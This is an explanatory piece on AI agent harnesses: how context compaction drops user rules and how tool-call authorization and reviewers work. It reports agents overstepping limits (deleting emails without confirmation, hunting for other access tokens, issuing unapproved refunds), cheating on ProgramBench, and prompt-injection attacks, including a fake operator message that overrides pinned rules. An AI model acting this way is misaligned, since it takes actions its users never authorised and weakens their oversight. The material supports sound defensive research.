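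Research agents are particularly at risk of overlooking information they have been given, because they may read dozens of pages before answering. Models tend to use a long context less well than a short one, even if it contains everything they need. Engineers call this context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which it reduced accuracy by 14% to 85%.

Newer models can still find a specific item in a very long text. When Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and asked whether particular addresses were among them, it answered 98% of the questions correctly. But those questions told the model exactly what to find, whereas a model that reads a warning on page 12 of a 40-page document has to take it into account in a decision without being asked about it.

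### Context, stored memory and the environment

Between steps, information can be in three places. The context holds what the model receives now. Stored memory is what the harness keeps outside the context, such as the trace, saved results and the agent's notes. The model can use it only after the harness or a tool call brings it back into the context. The environment is the outside world the agent works on, such as the shop's orders and payments or a programmer's files. It exists independently of the agent, and other people can change it.

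The agent's notes can disagree with the records in outside systems. The notes may list order 1042 as waiting for a refund when the payment provider's records show that the money has already been sent. The agent should trust the provider, and it can check with one tool call. But the provider has no record of the manager's rule about refunds over $200. If that rule leaves the context, the agent can recover it only from stored memory, and only if something prompts it to look there.

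Tirmazi and colleagues point out that many agents already store their full transcripts, but these can outgrow the context window, so more storage wouldn't solve the problem. In principle, the harness could write a new summary from the full transcript for every request. They estimate that this would cost $13 and take 26 minutes per request for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, at the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Most agents therefore carry one summary forward, and the next compaction starts from that summary rather than from the original conversation.

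### One compaction, step by step

Harnesses usually compact when the history fills about 90% to 95% of the context window. Some start much earlier to avoid context rot and reduce cost. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic recommends compacting as early as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some tasks.

Tirmazi and colleagues give an example with Codex. A user asks it to fix a type error in a file called `main.py`. The model reads the file, finds the fault on line 42 and patches it. Then it runs the tests, and their output is so long that the history passes the threshold. A compaction then goes roughly as follows:

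```
1. The harness pauses the task.
2. It sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarize it.
3. The model writes a summary.
4. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt,
   the summary and an instruction to continue.
5. The agent takes its next step from this new context.
```

If the summary omits the test failures or the patch, the agent can recover them by rerunning the tests or rereading the file. It cannot recover the user's request this way, because no file or test contains a copy.

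Chen and colleagues found several harmful summaries in real runs. One agent had to remove the calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. After it finished the first file, the summary changed the task to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the second file. In a web research task, the summary left out the correct one of three candidate answers, and the agent never returned to it. Omissions like this caused about 90% of the failures they found.

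Neither run produced an error message during compaction. The agent's later steps were consistent with the summary, so they looked reasonable to anyone checking them against the summary alone.

### How much a summary can hold

A summary is a guess about what the agent will need later. The main result of Tirmazi and colleagues connects summaries to a problem in which Alice has the whole history and sends Bob one short message. Bob then receives a question that Alice didn't know and has to answer it from her message alone. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for a given set of questions and a given error rate, the smallest possible summary is exactly as long as the shortest message that would work for Bob. Computer scientists have studied such messages for decades under the name "one-way communication complexity", and the lower limits they have proved therefore apply to every summarizer, however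 good its model is.

For some questions, the limit is high. To answer without error whether any given item belongs to a list, the summary has to identify the whole list. If the list contains N items out of U possible ones, this takes at least

```
N × log2(U / N) bits.
```

To remember which 60 of 6,000 March orders it has refunded, the refund agent needs at least 60 × log2(100), or about 400 bits. That is the size of 50 ordinary characters, so a short list of order numbers fits easily, but a list of thousands of web addresses doesn't.

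Tirmazi and colleagues used their 15,000 addresses to test Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They told the service that every later question would ask whether an address was on the list. It reduced about 500,000 tokens to a summary of roughly 1,800 characters, which mostly described what sorts of addresses the list contained. In three trials, the model then got 50.5% to 55.5% of the questions wrong, no better than chance. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this kind of question, would have been wrong about a third of the time. The test covers only one service and one kind of question. The theorem concerns only how much information a summary must contain. Whether a language model could write or decode such a dense code is an open problem.

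The limit explains why summaries lose long lists, but not why they lose short rules like "Ask me before any refund over $200", which take up almost no space.

### What summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues measured how well an agent worked after compaction and whether its rules survived. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode on three kinds of long task. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a test.

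They first varied the context length at which the harness compacted, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini rarely filled enough of its context to trigger a compaction, so its results are weak evidence about the threshold's effect.

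They then compared five strategies at the lowest threshold. The PaperBench scores show the clearest differences.

| Strategy | What the harness does | PaperBench result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary (the default) | The agent's own model summarizes the history | GPT-5.4 scores 0.59 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.38 |
| Tool-output pruning | Also replaces old tool results with placeholders | Close to the default for all models |
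| Saved history | Also writes the full history to a file and gives the agent its location | Close to the default for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex falls to about 0.24 |
| Reasoning removal | Deletes the model's older reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43; no loss for the other two |
| Small-model summary | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | No clear change for Opus 4.6; GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18 |

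No strategy clearly beat the default on any of the three benchmarks. But the sample included only three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs for each combination of task and settings. On PostTrainBench, the results varied too much to show whether the threshold had any effect.

The summaries preserved the rules less well than the scores. ProgramBench's instructions include three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summary prompt contained an explicit instruction to include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist."

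GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models also compacted far more often than Opus, so some of the rise in the pooled average may come from their larger share of the later summaries. But once a summary omits a rule, later summaries are unlikely to recover it, because the model writing the next one works from a text that no longer contains the rule.

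Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each rule was present. To check its accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed closely, but in 16 of their 21 disagreements the model had marked a rule as present when the researcher considered it missing, so the actual losses may be slightly larger than reported.

Some agents cheated on ProgramBench, but they started before the first compaction, so the study doesn't show that losing the rules caused the cheating. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be more likely to leave that rule out of its summary, in which case the cheating would have led to the loss of the rule.

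People often add instructions as the work goes on, so Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries kept 81% overall, or about 75% according to a second judge from a different model family. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to change.

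Salle and colleagues suggest that a model leaves prohibitions out of its summaries because it concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without them. The agent can recover most other lost details from the files on disk. If the user asked for a search box, the half-finished program probably contains one, which the agent can find by rereading the code. But if the user said "leave the login page alone," the agent can't recover that rule from the files, because an untouched login page looks like any other file. An agent can therefore score steadily on a benchmark with a fixed goal and saved files even while its summaries lose the user's rules.

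### Keeping rules apart from the summary

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether losing a rule leads an agent to take forbidden actions. The experiment followed a February 2026 incident in which Meta's director of AI alignment reported that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue," it deleted emails in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

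Even when the user's next message repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions, so it had the instruction but didn't follow it. The summaries may have contributed, because at least one had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger set of tests, mostly by inserting rules into long conversations, and the summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. On 126 constraints from real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. The 81% in the Claude Code sessions is far higher, but more than a third of the constraints in those sessions described features to build, which summaries usually keep. Wang and colleagues counted only constraints that could disappear without changing the main task, and they mostly used smaller open-weight models to write the summaries.

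Careful wording helped only a little. With one of the better summarizers, marking an instruction as important raised its survival from 24% to 38% in conversations with many tool calls. Instructions near the end of a conversation usually survived more often than those at the start, where users normally state the rules. More rules survived when the history was shorter, about 90% in the best case at 10,000 tokens. But compacting earlier means compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues measured only one compaction at a time.

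Their remedy is to keep the rules in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint into the list, which the harness adds to the end of every summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the rules. On questions that offered one permitted and one forbidden option, the share of permitted answers rose from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%. A working version would also have to handle changes to the rules. If the manager raised the limit to $500 and the harness only added to the list, the agent would receive both limits.

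In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) isolated the effect of the missing rule more directly. Each test gave an agent a rule, a stretch of unrelated work and then a request that would break the rule. Chen tested seven models on nine such tasks under several conditions. None broke a rule while it was visible in the full history. After the history was compacted once, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when nobody had stated the rule.

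Two further tests suggest that the rule's absence caused the rise, rather than longer histories or weaker models. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none after Chen put it back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. How well an agent appears to follow rules can therefore depend on which model writes its summaries.

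Compaction raised violations most for rules specific to one company. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general norms that models already learn in training, such as protecting customers' personal data. The manager's $200 rule is also vulnerable, because a model would not learn that number in training.

The size of these effects depends partly on how short the summaries were, and Chen deliberately set a tight word limit. With 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of runs, compared with 23% surviving and violations in 28% of runs with 15 words. The experiments also ended with a request designed to break the rule, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave in daily use.

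Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, exempts the rule from compaction. The harness keeps the exact wording and inserts it again after each summary. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. In a separate test with three models, the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them needlessly cautious. A rule placed in the system prompt was equally safe, because harnesses normally carry that text over unchanged, but a user who types a rule mid-conversation usually can't edit the system prompt.

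Pinning didn't prevent violations in every test, however. In a harder test with three models, Chen added a fake message from the system's operator that claimed to replace the pinned rules, and violations rose from zero to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as impossible to override only reduced this to 10%. In the inbox experiment, agents also broke a rule they had just received. Keeping a rule in the context makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a limit that must always hold needs a check outside the model.

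Chen and colleagues' Slipstream system checks the summary instead. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues from the full history. A judge model then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps and has it corrected if those steps relied on something missing from it. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points on coding and web research tasks and reduced total time by up to 39.7%. The method suits facts that the agent needs soon, since most errors in the tests appeared within three steps. It would probably not catch the omission of a rule that matters only when the agent reaches a large refund thirty steps later.

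### The missing rows and the missing rule

The refund agent's first search should find 60 orders, but the tool returns only the first 50, and its output doesn't indicate that there are more. Four of the 50 are for more than $200. The other ten orders, including a fifth over $200, never enter the context. The model correctly reads everything it receives. A cautious agent might suspect that a total of exactly 50 means the results were cut off, but the plan doesn't include a second count.

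The harness saves the rows to a file, and the agent works down the list, looking up each order and payment before it issues a refund. It has refunded 23 orders, none of them over $200, when the history passes the threshold. The model writes this summary:

```
Goal: refund the customers double-charged in March.
Done: search returned 50 orders, saved in march_orders.csv.
      Refunded the first 23.
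Next: refund the remaining 27, then report that the task is complete.
```

Everything in the summary about the past is accurate, and the agent has what it needs to continue, since it can reopen the file and ask the payment provider which refunds have gone through. But the summary has replaced the manager's first message, which contained her rule, and the agent's plan, which contained the step that applied it. The four large orders are among the remaining 27, and the model now has no instruction to treat them differently. Whether those refunds go out without the manager's approval depends on what the harness does with the tool calls.

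## Who decides whether an action is allowed?

After the compaction, the refund agent continues from a summary that omits the $200 rule. It reaches an order with a duplicate charge of $340, and the model writes a refund call for that amount. The harness can still block the call before any money moves.

Being able, permitted and instructed to act are separate things. The agent is able to refund the $340, but it isn't permitted to without asking. If shop policy lets it correct any small double charge, it is permitted to refund one from April, even though the manager's instruction covers only March. If a March customer has since closed the card account, the agent has an instruction it is unable to carry out. An instruction also doesn't always give permission, since a temporary assistant with no authority over refunds can still type a request for one.

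Agents have taken actions that were related to the user's goal but that the user had not authorised, even when the user had no bad intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes cases adapted from the company's incident log. One agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other access tokens. Another, asked to "clean up old branches," tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies.

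Employees have more reasons than AI agents to hold back from an action. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) points out that professional duty, supervision or fear for their jobs often stops people from doing things they are able and formally permitted to do. Organisations can build some of these restraints into software, for example by requiring a second approval, but others have no obvious equivalent.

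### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer scientists worked out the basic rules for such decisions when many people began to share one computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is accountable for their use. One of their eight design principles is least privilege, which means that a program or user should hold only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards. Under this principle, the refund agent would get read access to orders and payments, and a credential for refunds of up to $200.

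Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access and calls for caution about reusing old results. The system should also deny access by default, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks legitimate work, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let something through unnoticed.

Least privilege reduces what a program can do, but a program may still use a necessary privilege for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there could write to its own system folder so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

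The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and couldn't specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed the capability token, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it.

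An agent that reads untrusted text while holding its user's credentials has the same problem. Suppose a customer writes a demand for money in an order's notes field. The model receives that note in the same context as the manager's request, and any refund call it then writes goes out with the shop's credential. The call doesn't record which text led to it. Engineers call text planted to redirect an agent this way prompt injection.

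Capability tokens help less here than they did with the compiler. A token for one order would prevent a note from redirecting the money to another order. But if the agent properly holds a token that covers all of March, someone still has to decide whether the manager wanted a particular refund.

### One decision about one call

That decision needs five pieces of information.

| Question | Answer for the $340 refund | A possible reason to refuse |
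|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The refund agent, in this run | The call comes from another agent or a cancelled run |
| On whose behalf? | The manager | The request came from someone who can't order refunds |
| For which operation? | A refund to the original card | The agent may only read payments |
| With which arguments? | The order number and $340 | The amount exceeds $200 and nobody has approved it |
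| In which task? | Correcting double charges from March | The order is from April |

Here the amount is the only reason to refuse, so a check that ignores the arguments would let the call through.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a check that covers most of this list. The agent's request contains its identity, the session, the tool, the arguments and a declared purpose. A policy engine outside the model refuses the request if the agent has lost its good standing through earlier anomalies, if the tool isn't in the catalogue, or if the policy doesn't list that purpose for the tool. It also refuses if the agent has skipped a required earlier step or already holds a permission that would be dangerous combined with the new one. Otherwise, the engine signs a capability token for one action on one resource. In the sample banking policy, a transfer token allows one call within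 30 seconds. A separate gateway verifies the token just before the tool runs.

The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model writes it, and the engine can confirm only that the purpose is on the list. It is more reliable to check where the arguments came from. The policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as free text in a retrieved document. The engine rejects the call if a protected argument, such as the recipient of a payment, appears only in untrusted text.

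The manager never typed an order number or an amount, so every argument in the refund call comes from a search result. In its refund policy, the shop would have to trust the provider's payment records but not the notes that customers write.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On tasks without an attack, the completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still succeeded targeted only what the model wrote to the user, which a check on tool calls can't affect. Others used an argument or data field that the policy didn't protect.

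A correct approval can become outdated before the system acts on it. Shajari describes a trading order that a system approves and queues. While the order waits, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. Shajari's design gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, and the program that submits the order rejects any approval with an old number. He has tested this only in simulated trading.

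### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Many agents have no such check unless a developer adds one. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of three agent-building toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for a fixed check that runs between the model's output and the operation, examines the actual argument values, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

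All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. By default, none checks the values the model supplies for a tool's arguments. LangChain's standard path finds the tool by name, usually confirms that the arguments have the right format, and runs it. Stripe's toolkit also limits the types of operation and what the account key can access, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add a human approval step or a policy check. The audit didn't cover any checks on Stripe's own servers.

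The format check accepts refunds of both 34 and 340, even if the agent may issue only the smaller one without approval. Passing this check is easy to mistake for authorisation.

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, adds the missing decision:

```
deny if the policy does not list the tool
deny if a restricted argument is not on its approved list
deny if the amount is not a finite number from 0 to the ceiling
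deny if a required key against repeat payments is missing
otherwise allow
treat any error as a denial
```

The lists and the ceiling must come from people or systems that the model can't influence. If the agent could set its own limits, text that corrupted a call could corrupt those limits too.

In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default path changed a merchant's payout account to one that nobody had approved. ScopeGate denied the identical call. After a repair, it also denied all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An early version had accepted an amount with the special value "not a number", because checking whether that value exceeds the ceiling returns false. In another run, a model received the reason for each denial and tried again, and ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in one set of tests. These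 tests were small and run by ScopeGate's designer, so they show that such a gate can work but are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

Such a gate matters more with cheaper models. In a related comparison of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. In these trials, the malicious text presented the action as part of the user's task.

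ScopeGate can allow or deny a call, but the manager's rule also requires a way to ask her. Denying the $340 refund would protect the shop's money, but the harness would still need a way to send her the request and record her reply. A ceiling on each call also doesn't limit the total, so an agent could split a large refund into two small ones.

### Permissions that can only narrow

Agents often hand part of a task to a subagent, which is another run of a model with its own context. If the refund agent gave the remaining 27 orders to a subagent, the harness would have to decide what that subagent may do.

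Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply a strict rule: an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have. Each grant lists a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may use, the destinations it may send data to and the number of further handoffs allowed. A child's grant is valid only if

```
purpose(child)        lies within      purpose(parent)
data(child)           is a subset of   data(parent)
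operations(child)     is a subset of   operations(parent)
destinations(child)   is a subset of   destinations(parent)
handoffs left(child)  is less than     handoffs left(parent)
```

When someone revokes a grant, every grant derived from it ends too. Otherwise, a subagent may start a queued job after a person has cancelled the task. In tests, DelegateGuard stopped all five such late actions, while a plain list of allowed destinations let them through.

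Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the rule has a limit. Suppose an agent may post comments that outsiders can read. A check that considers who is posting and where, but not what the comment contains, gives the same answer for a harmless comment and one that contains a secret. Of 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority, three got through, all in this way. A filter that looked for the secret in the content caught every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

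Narrowing also can't fix a first grant that is too broad. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient external destination to the first grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none under a minimal grant. The shop has the same weakness because its agent starts with a credential for refunds of any size, and a subagent could receive that credential without breaking the rule.

Delegation can also make an unauthorised task look authorised. A subagent gets its instructions from the parent agent, so a reviewer that sees only the subagent's run will treat those instructions as the user's own. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over, and checks the subagent's actions before the results go back to the parent.

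### Does a reviewer divide authority or copy it?

Adding a second agent doesn't necessarily add a check. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it does by finding the smallest groups of participants, human or model, that can bring about a given outcome. A reviewer separates authority if the outcome requires both the reviewer and the agent. If either can bring it about alone, the system has copied authority, and a mistake by either one can cause a bad outcome.

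A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The average over all outcomes is its overall score. With Codex set to ask the user, the main agent could bring about 318 of 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval:

```
(318 × 1 + 279 × 1/2) / 599 = 0.764
```

Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations of three coding agents. Nine of the configurations show the main patterns. The 599 outcomes include deleting a file outside the working folder and reading stored credentials.

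| Configuration | Outcomes possible | Possible for the main agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking the user | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, with a model reviewer | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 |

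Codex's Full Access setting mainly removes the second participant from 279 possible outcomes, and adds only two new ones. OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the ordinary file-editing tool but leaves the command line available, so the agent can still do everything it could before. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the command line as well, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

Gemini's model reviewer separates authority, because almost every action now requires its approval. Codex's reviewer must approve 279 outcomes, but it can also bring about 134 others by itself. Codex's subagents are copies of the main agent with the same permissions. In OpenCode, even a subagent intended only for exploring code can do everything the main agent can.

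The measurements also show why a check on requests works best with a sandbox. In both Codex and OpenCode, Chen and colleagues found ways to reach a protected result without triggering the check on the command. In Codex, the sandbox still blocked deletions outside the working folder, so the agent needed a reviewer for those. OpenCode had no sandbox around such commands, so the agent could delete files outside the folder without a reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported these findings privately to both developers in September 2026, and caution that this doesn't imply either developer has confirmed the findings.

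AuthorityLens measures what is possible, so a rare and disastrous outcome has the same weight as a common and trivial one. It also counts a reviewer who approves everything as a full participant.

### Rules, model reviewers and people

A fixed rule, a model and a person can each make the decision, but they are good at judging different things.

| Who decides | Judges well | Judges badly | Main cost |
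|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Amounts, identities, approved lists | Anything nobody wrote down | Writing and maintaining the rules |
| Model reviewer | Unfamiliar commands and their likely effects | Whether the user's consent covers this action | Extra model calls; some wrong decisions |
| Person | Intentions and facts missing from the records | Long series of similar requests | Attention and delay |

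Fixed rules are fast to check, and all the checks that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed took less than a fifth of a millisecond. But a mistake can make the rules too loose or too strict. In the DelegateGuard tests, allowing one destination too many let attacks through, and leaving out one operation blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

Model reviewers can consider actions that no rule anticipated. Claude Code's auto mode sends an action to a separate model unless a fixed rule has already settled it. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps out most planted instructions. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

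Anthropic tested this reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of dangerous ones, though that figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated an earlier statement as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, hasn't agreed to overwrite the shared history. A reviewer could similarly misread "Refund the customers we double-charged in March" as consent to every refund, whatever the amount.

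Users know what they meant, but they stop reading permission prompts that come too often, a problem called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read some requests closely.

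Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

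Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so owners of real systems may be more careful. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the fall over a session.

Users also avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for the command line, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem in their principle of psychological acceptability, which says that people won't apply protection routinely and correctly if it is awkward to use.

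For the shop, comparing each refund with $200 needs no judgement, so a fixed rule can do it. The manager then has to consider five refunds instead of 60, so she is more likely to look at each one. A model reviewer could help with cases the rule can't settle, such as whether two similar charges were a mistake.

### Four refunds without approval

The shop's harness has none of these checks. Its `permitted` function confirms only that the refund tool is on the agent's list and that the arguments have the right format. The call for $340 passes, as do the calls for the other three large orders among the remaining 27. The payment credential allows any amount, so the provider accepts all four, and the manager is never asked about them.

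All four customers were owed the money, and the amounts are correct. She might well have approved every refund, but the agent didn't leave that decision to her.

The model didn't request approval because the rule was missing from the summary. The harness let the calls through because it didn't enforce a limit itself, which is a separate fault in authorization. A $200 ceiling in the harness, with a way to send larger refunds to the manager, would have stopped all four calls even after the model had lost the rule.

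## How does an allowed action change the outside world?

The refund agent comes to order 1042, for which the shop charged a customer $45 twice. The refund is under $200, so even a correct permission check would let it through. But permission only allows the harness to send a request. The payment provider moves the money on its own computers, which the shop doesn't control, and the only information the model receives about the result is the text that comes back.

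### One call, out and back

The Agentao runtime handles a tool call in four phases, which Jin and colleagues call plan, execute, format and sanitize. In the planning phase, the harness turns the model's output into a record with a fixed call ID, a tool name and decoded arguments. If the call is invalid, the model gets an error message and nothing runs. Otherwise, Agentao checks permission and dispatches the call. When the result arrives, the harness converts it into a message for the model and removes anything that the model or the host application shouldn't see.

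In the trace, the call ID links the permission decision to the start and end of the call. The end event records whether the call completed or failed, as far as Agentao could detect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their runtime can't guarantee what an external service does with an authorised request.

Harnesses can send such requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for connecting AI applications to tools. Each tool has an input schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the refund request and a successful result would look roughly like this:

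```
request:
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund",
            "arguments": {"order": 1042, "amount": 45.00}}}

result:
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Refunded $45.00 on order 1042"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

Between these two messages, the tool's server checks the arguments and contacts the payment provider. The provider then commits the refund, meaning it makes the change permanent in its own records.

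The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a server can no longer use the connection to tell that two calls belong together. If it needs to link them, it returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. Two identical refund requests look like two separate refunds unless something in them shows that they are for the same one.

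### What can go wrong on the way

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 385 faults from bug reports and fixes in 40 open-source agent projects. Its categories roughly match the stages of a tool call.

| Point in the call | Typical failure | Category | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, and later reading the result | The software assumes the wrong structure, type or encoding | Input interpretation | 59 |
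| Schema check | The request has unsupported or badly structured arguments | Tool invocation | 11 |
| Dispatch | The address is wrong, or credentials are missing | External access | 19 |
| Work on a file or database | The path or the database settings are wrong | Resource interaction | 21 |
| Several calls at once | Results arrive in the wrong order or get mixed up | System coordination | 6 |
| Return | The software hides an error or loses its details | Failure handling | 47 |

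The counts for all 14 categories add up to 370 instead of 385, so they give only rough proportions. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between data formats. For example, the Haystack framework crashed when a function returned nothing and the next step expected a pair of values.

A hidden error doesn't alert anyone the way a crash does. MindsDB, a data platform, hid errors from a delete operation, which could leave later steps relying on wrong information about the database. Faults inside the harness can also repeat an action. A configuration error in Langflow caused a whole pipeline to run several times, producing duplicate tool calls.

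These counts probably understate silent failures, because people can only report the faults they notice. For example, if the model writes order 1024 instead of 1042, the number still fits the schema, and the provider finds a real customer, issues the wrong refund, and returns a well-formed record of it.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification distinguishes protocol errors, such as an unknown tool name, from errors that occur while a tool runs, such as the failure of an outside service. It describes the second kind as feedback that helps models "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters." Retrying makes sense when a date was in the wrong format, but retrying a payment request that timed out can result in a second payment, because the first may already have gone through. The error flag is only true or false, so the tool has to report an unknown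 outcome in its text.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle this uncertainty. It used a sandbox with six simulated services, including billing and email, and recorded every effect in a ledger the agents couldn't see. Across 25,930 runs, it introduced faults such as timeouts and misleading server errors. A timeout could mean that the request never ran, that it ran but the reply was lost, or that it was still on its way. The agent received the same message in all three cases.

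When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always looked up the record before retrying, and they duplicated the effect in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. When the request was still on its way, the strong models' lookup found nothing, and they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because that fault produces no error message for the agent to investigate.

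Li proves that no agent can solve the problem of late requests by checking alone. An agent that always completes the task when the original request has vanished must send the request again at some point, perhaps after ten minutes. Suppose the original is instead slow and arrives after an hour. For the first ten minutes, the two situations look identical to the agent, so it sends the second request in both. When the original arrives, the service carries it out as well, and the action happens twice. An agent that never tries again avoids this, but it leaves the task unfinished whenever the first request has vanished.

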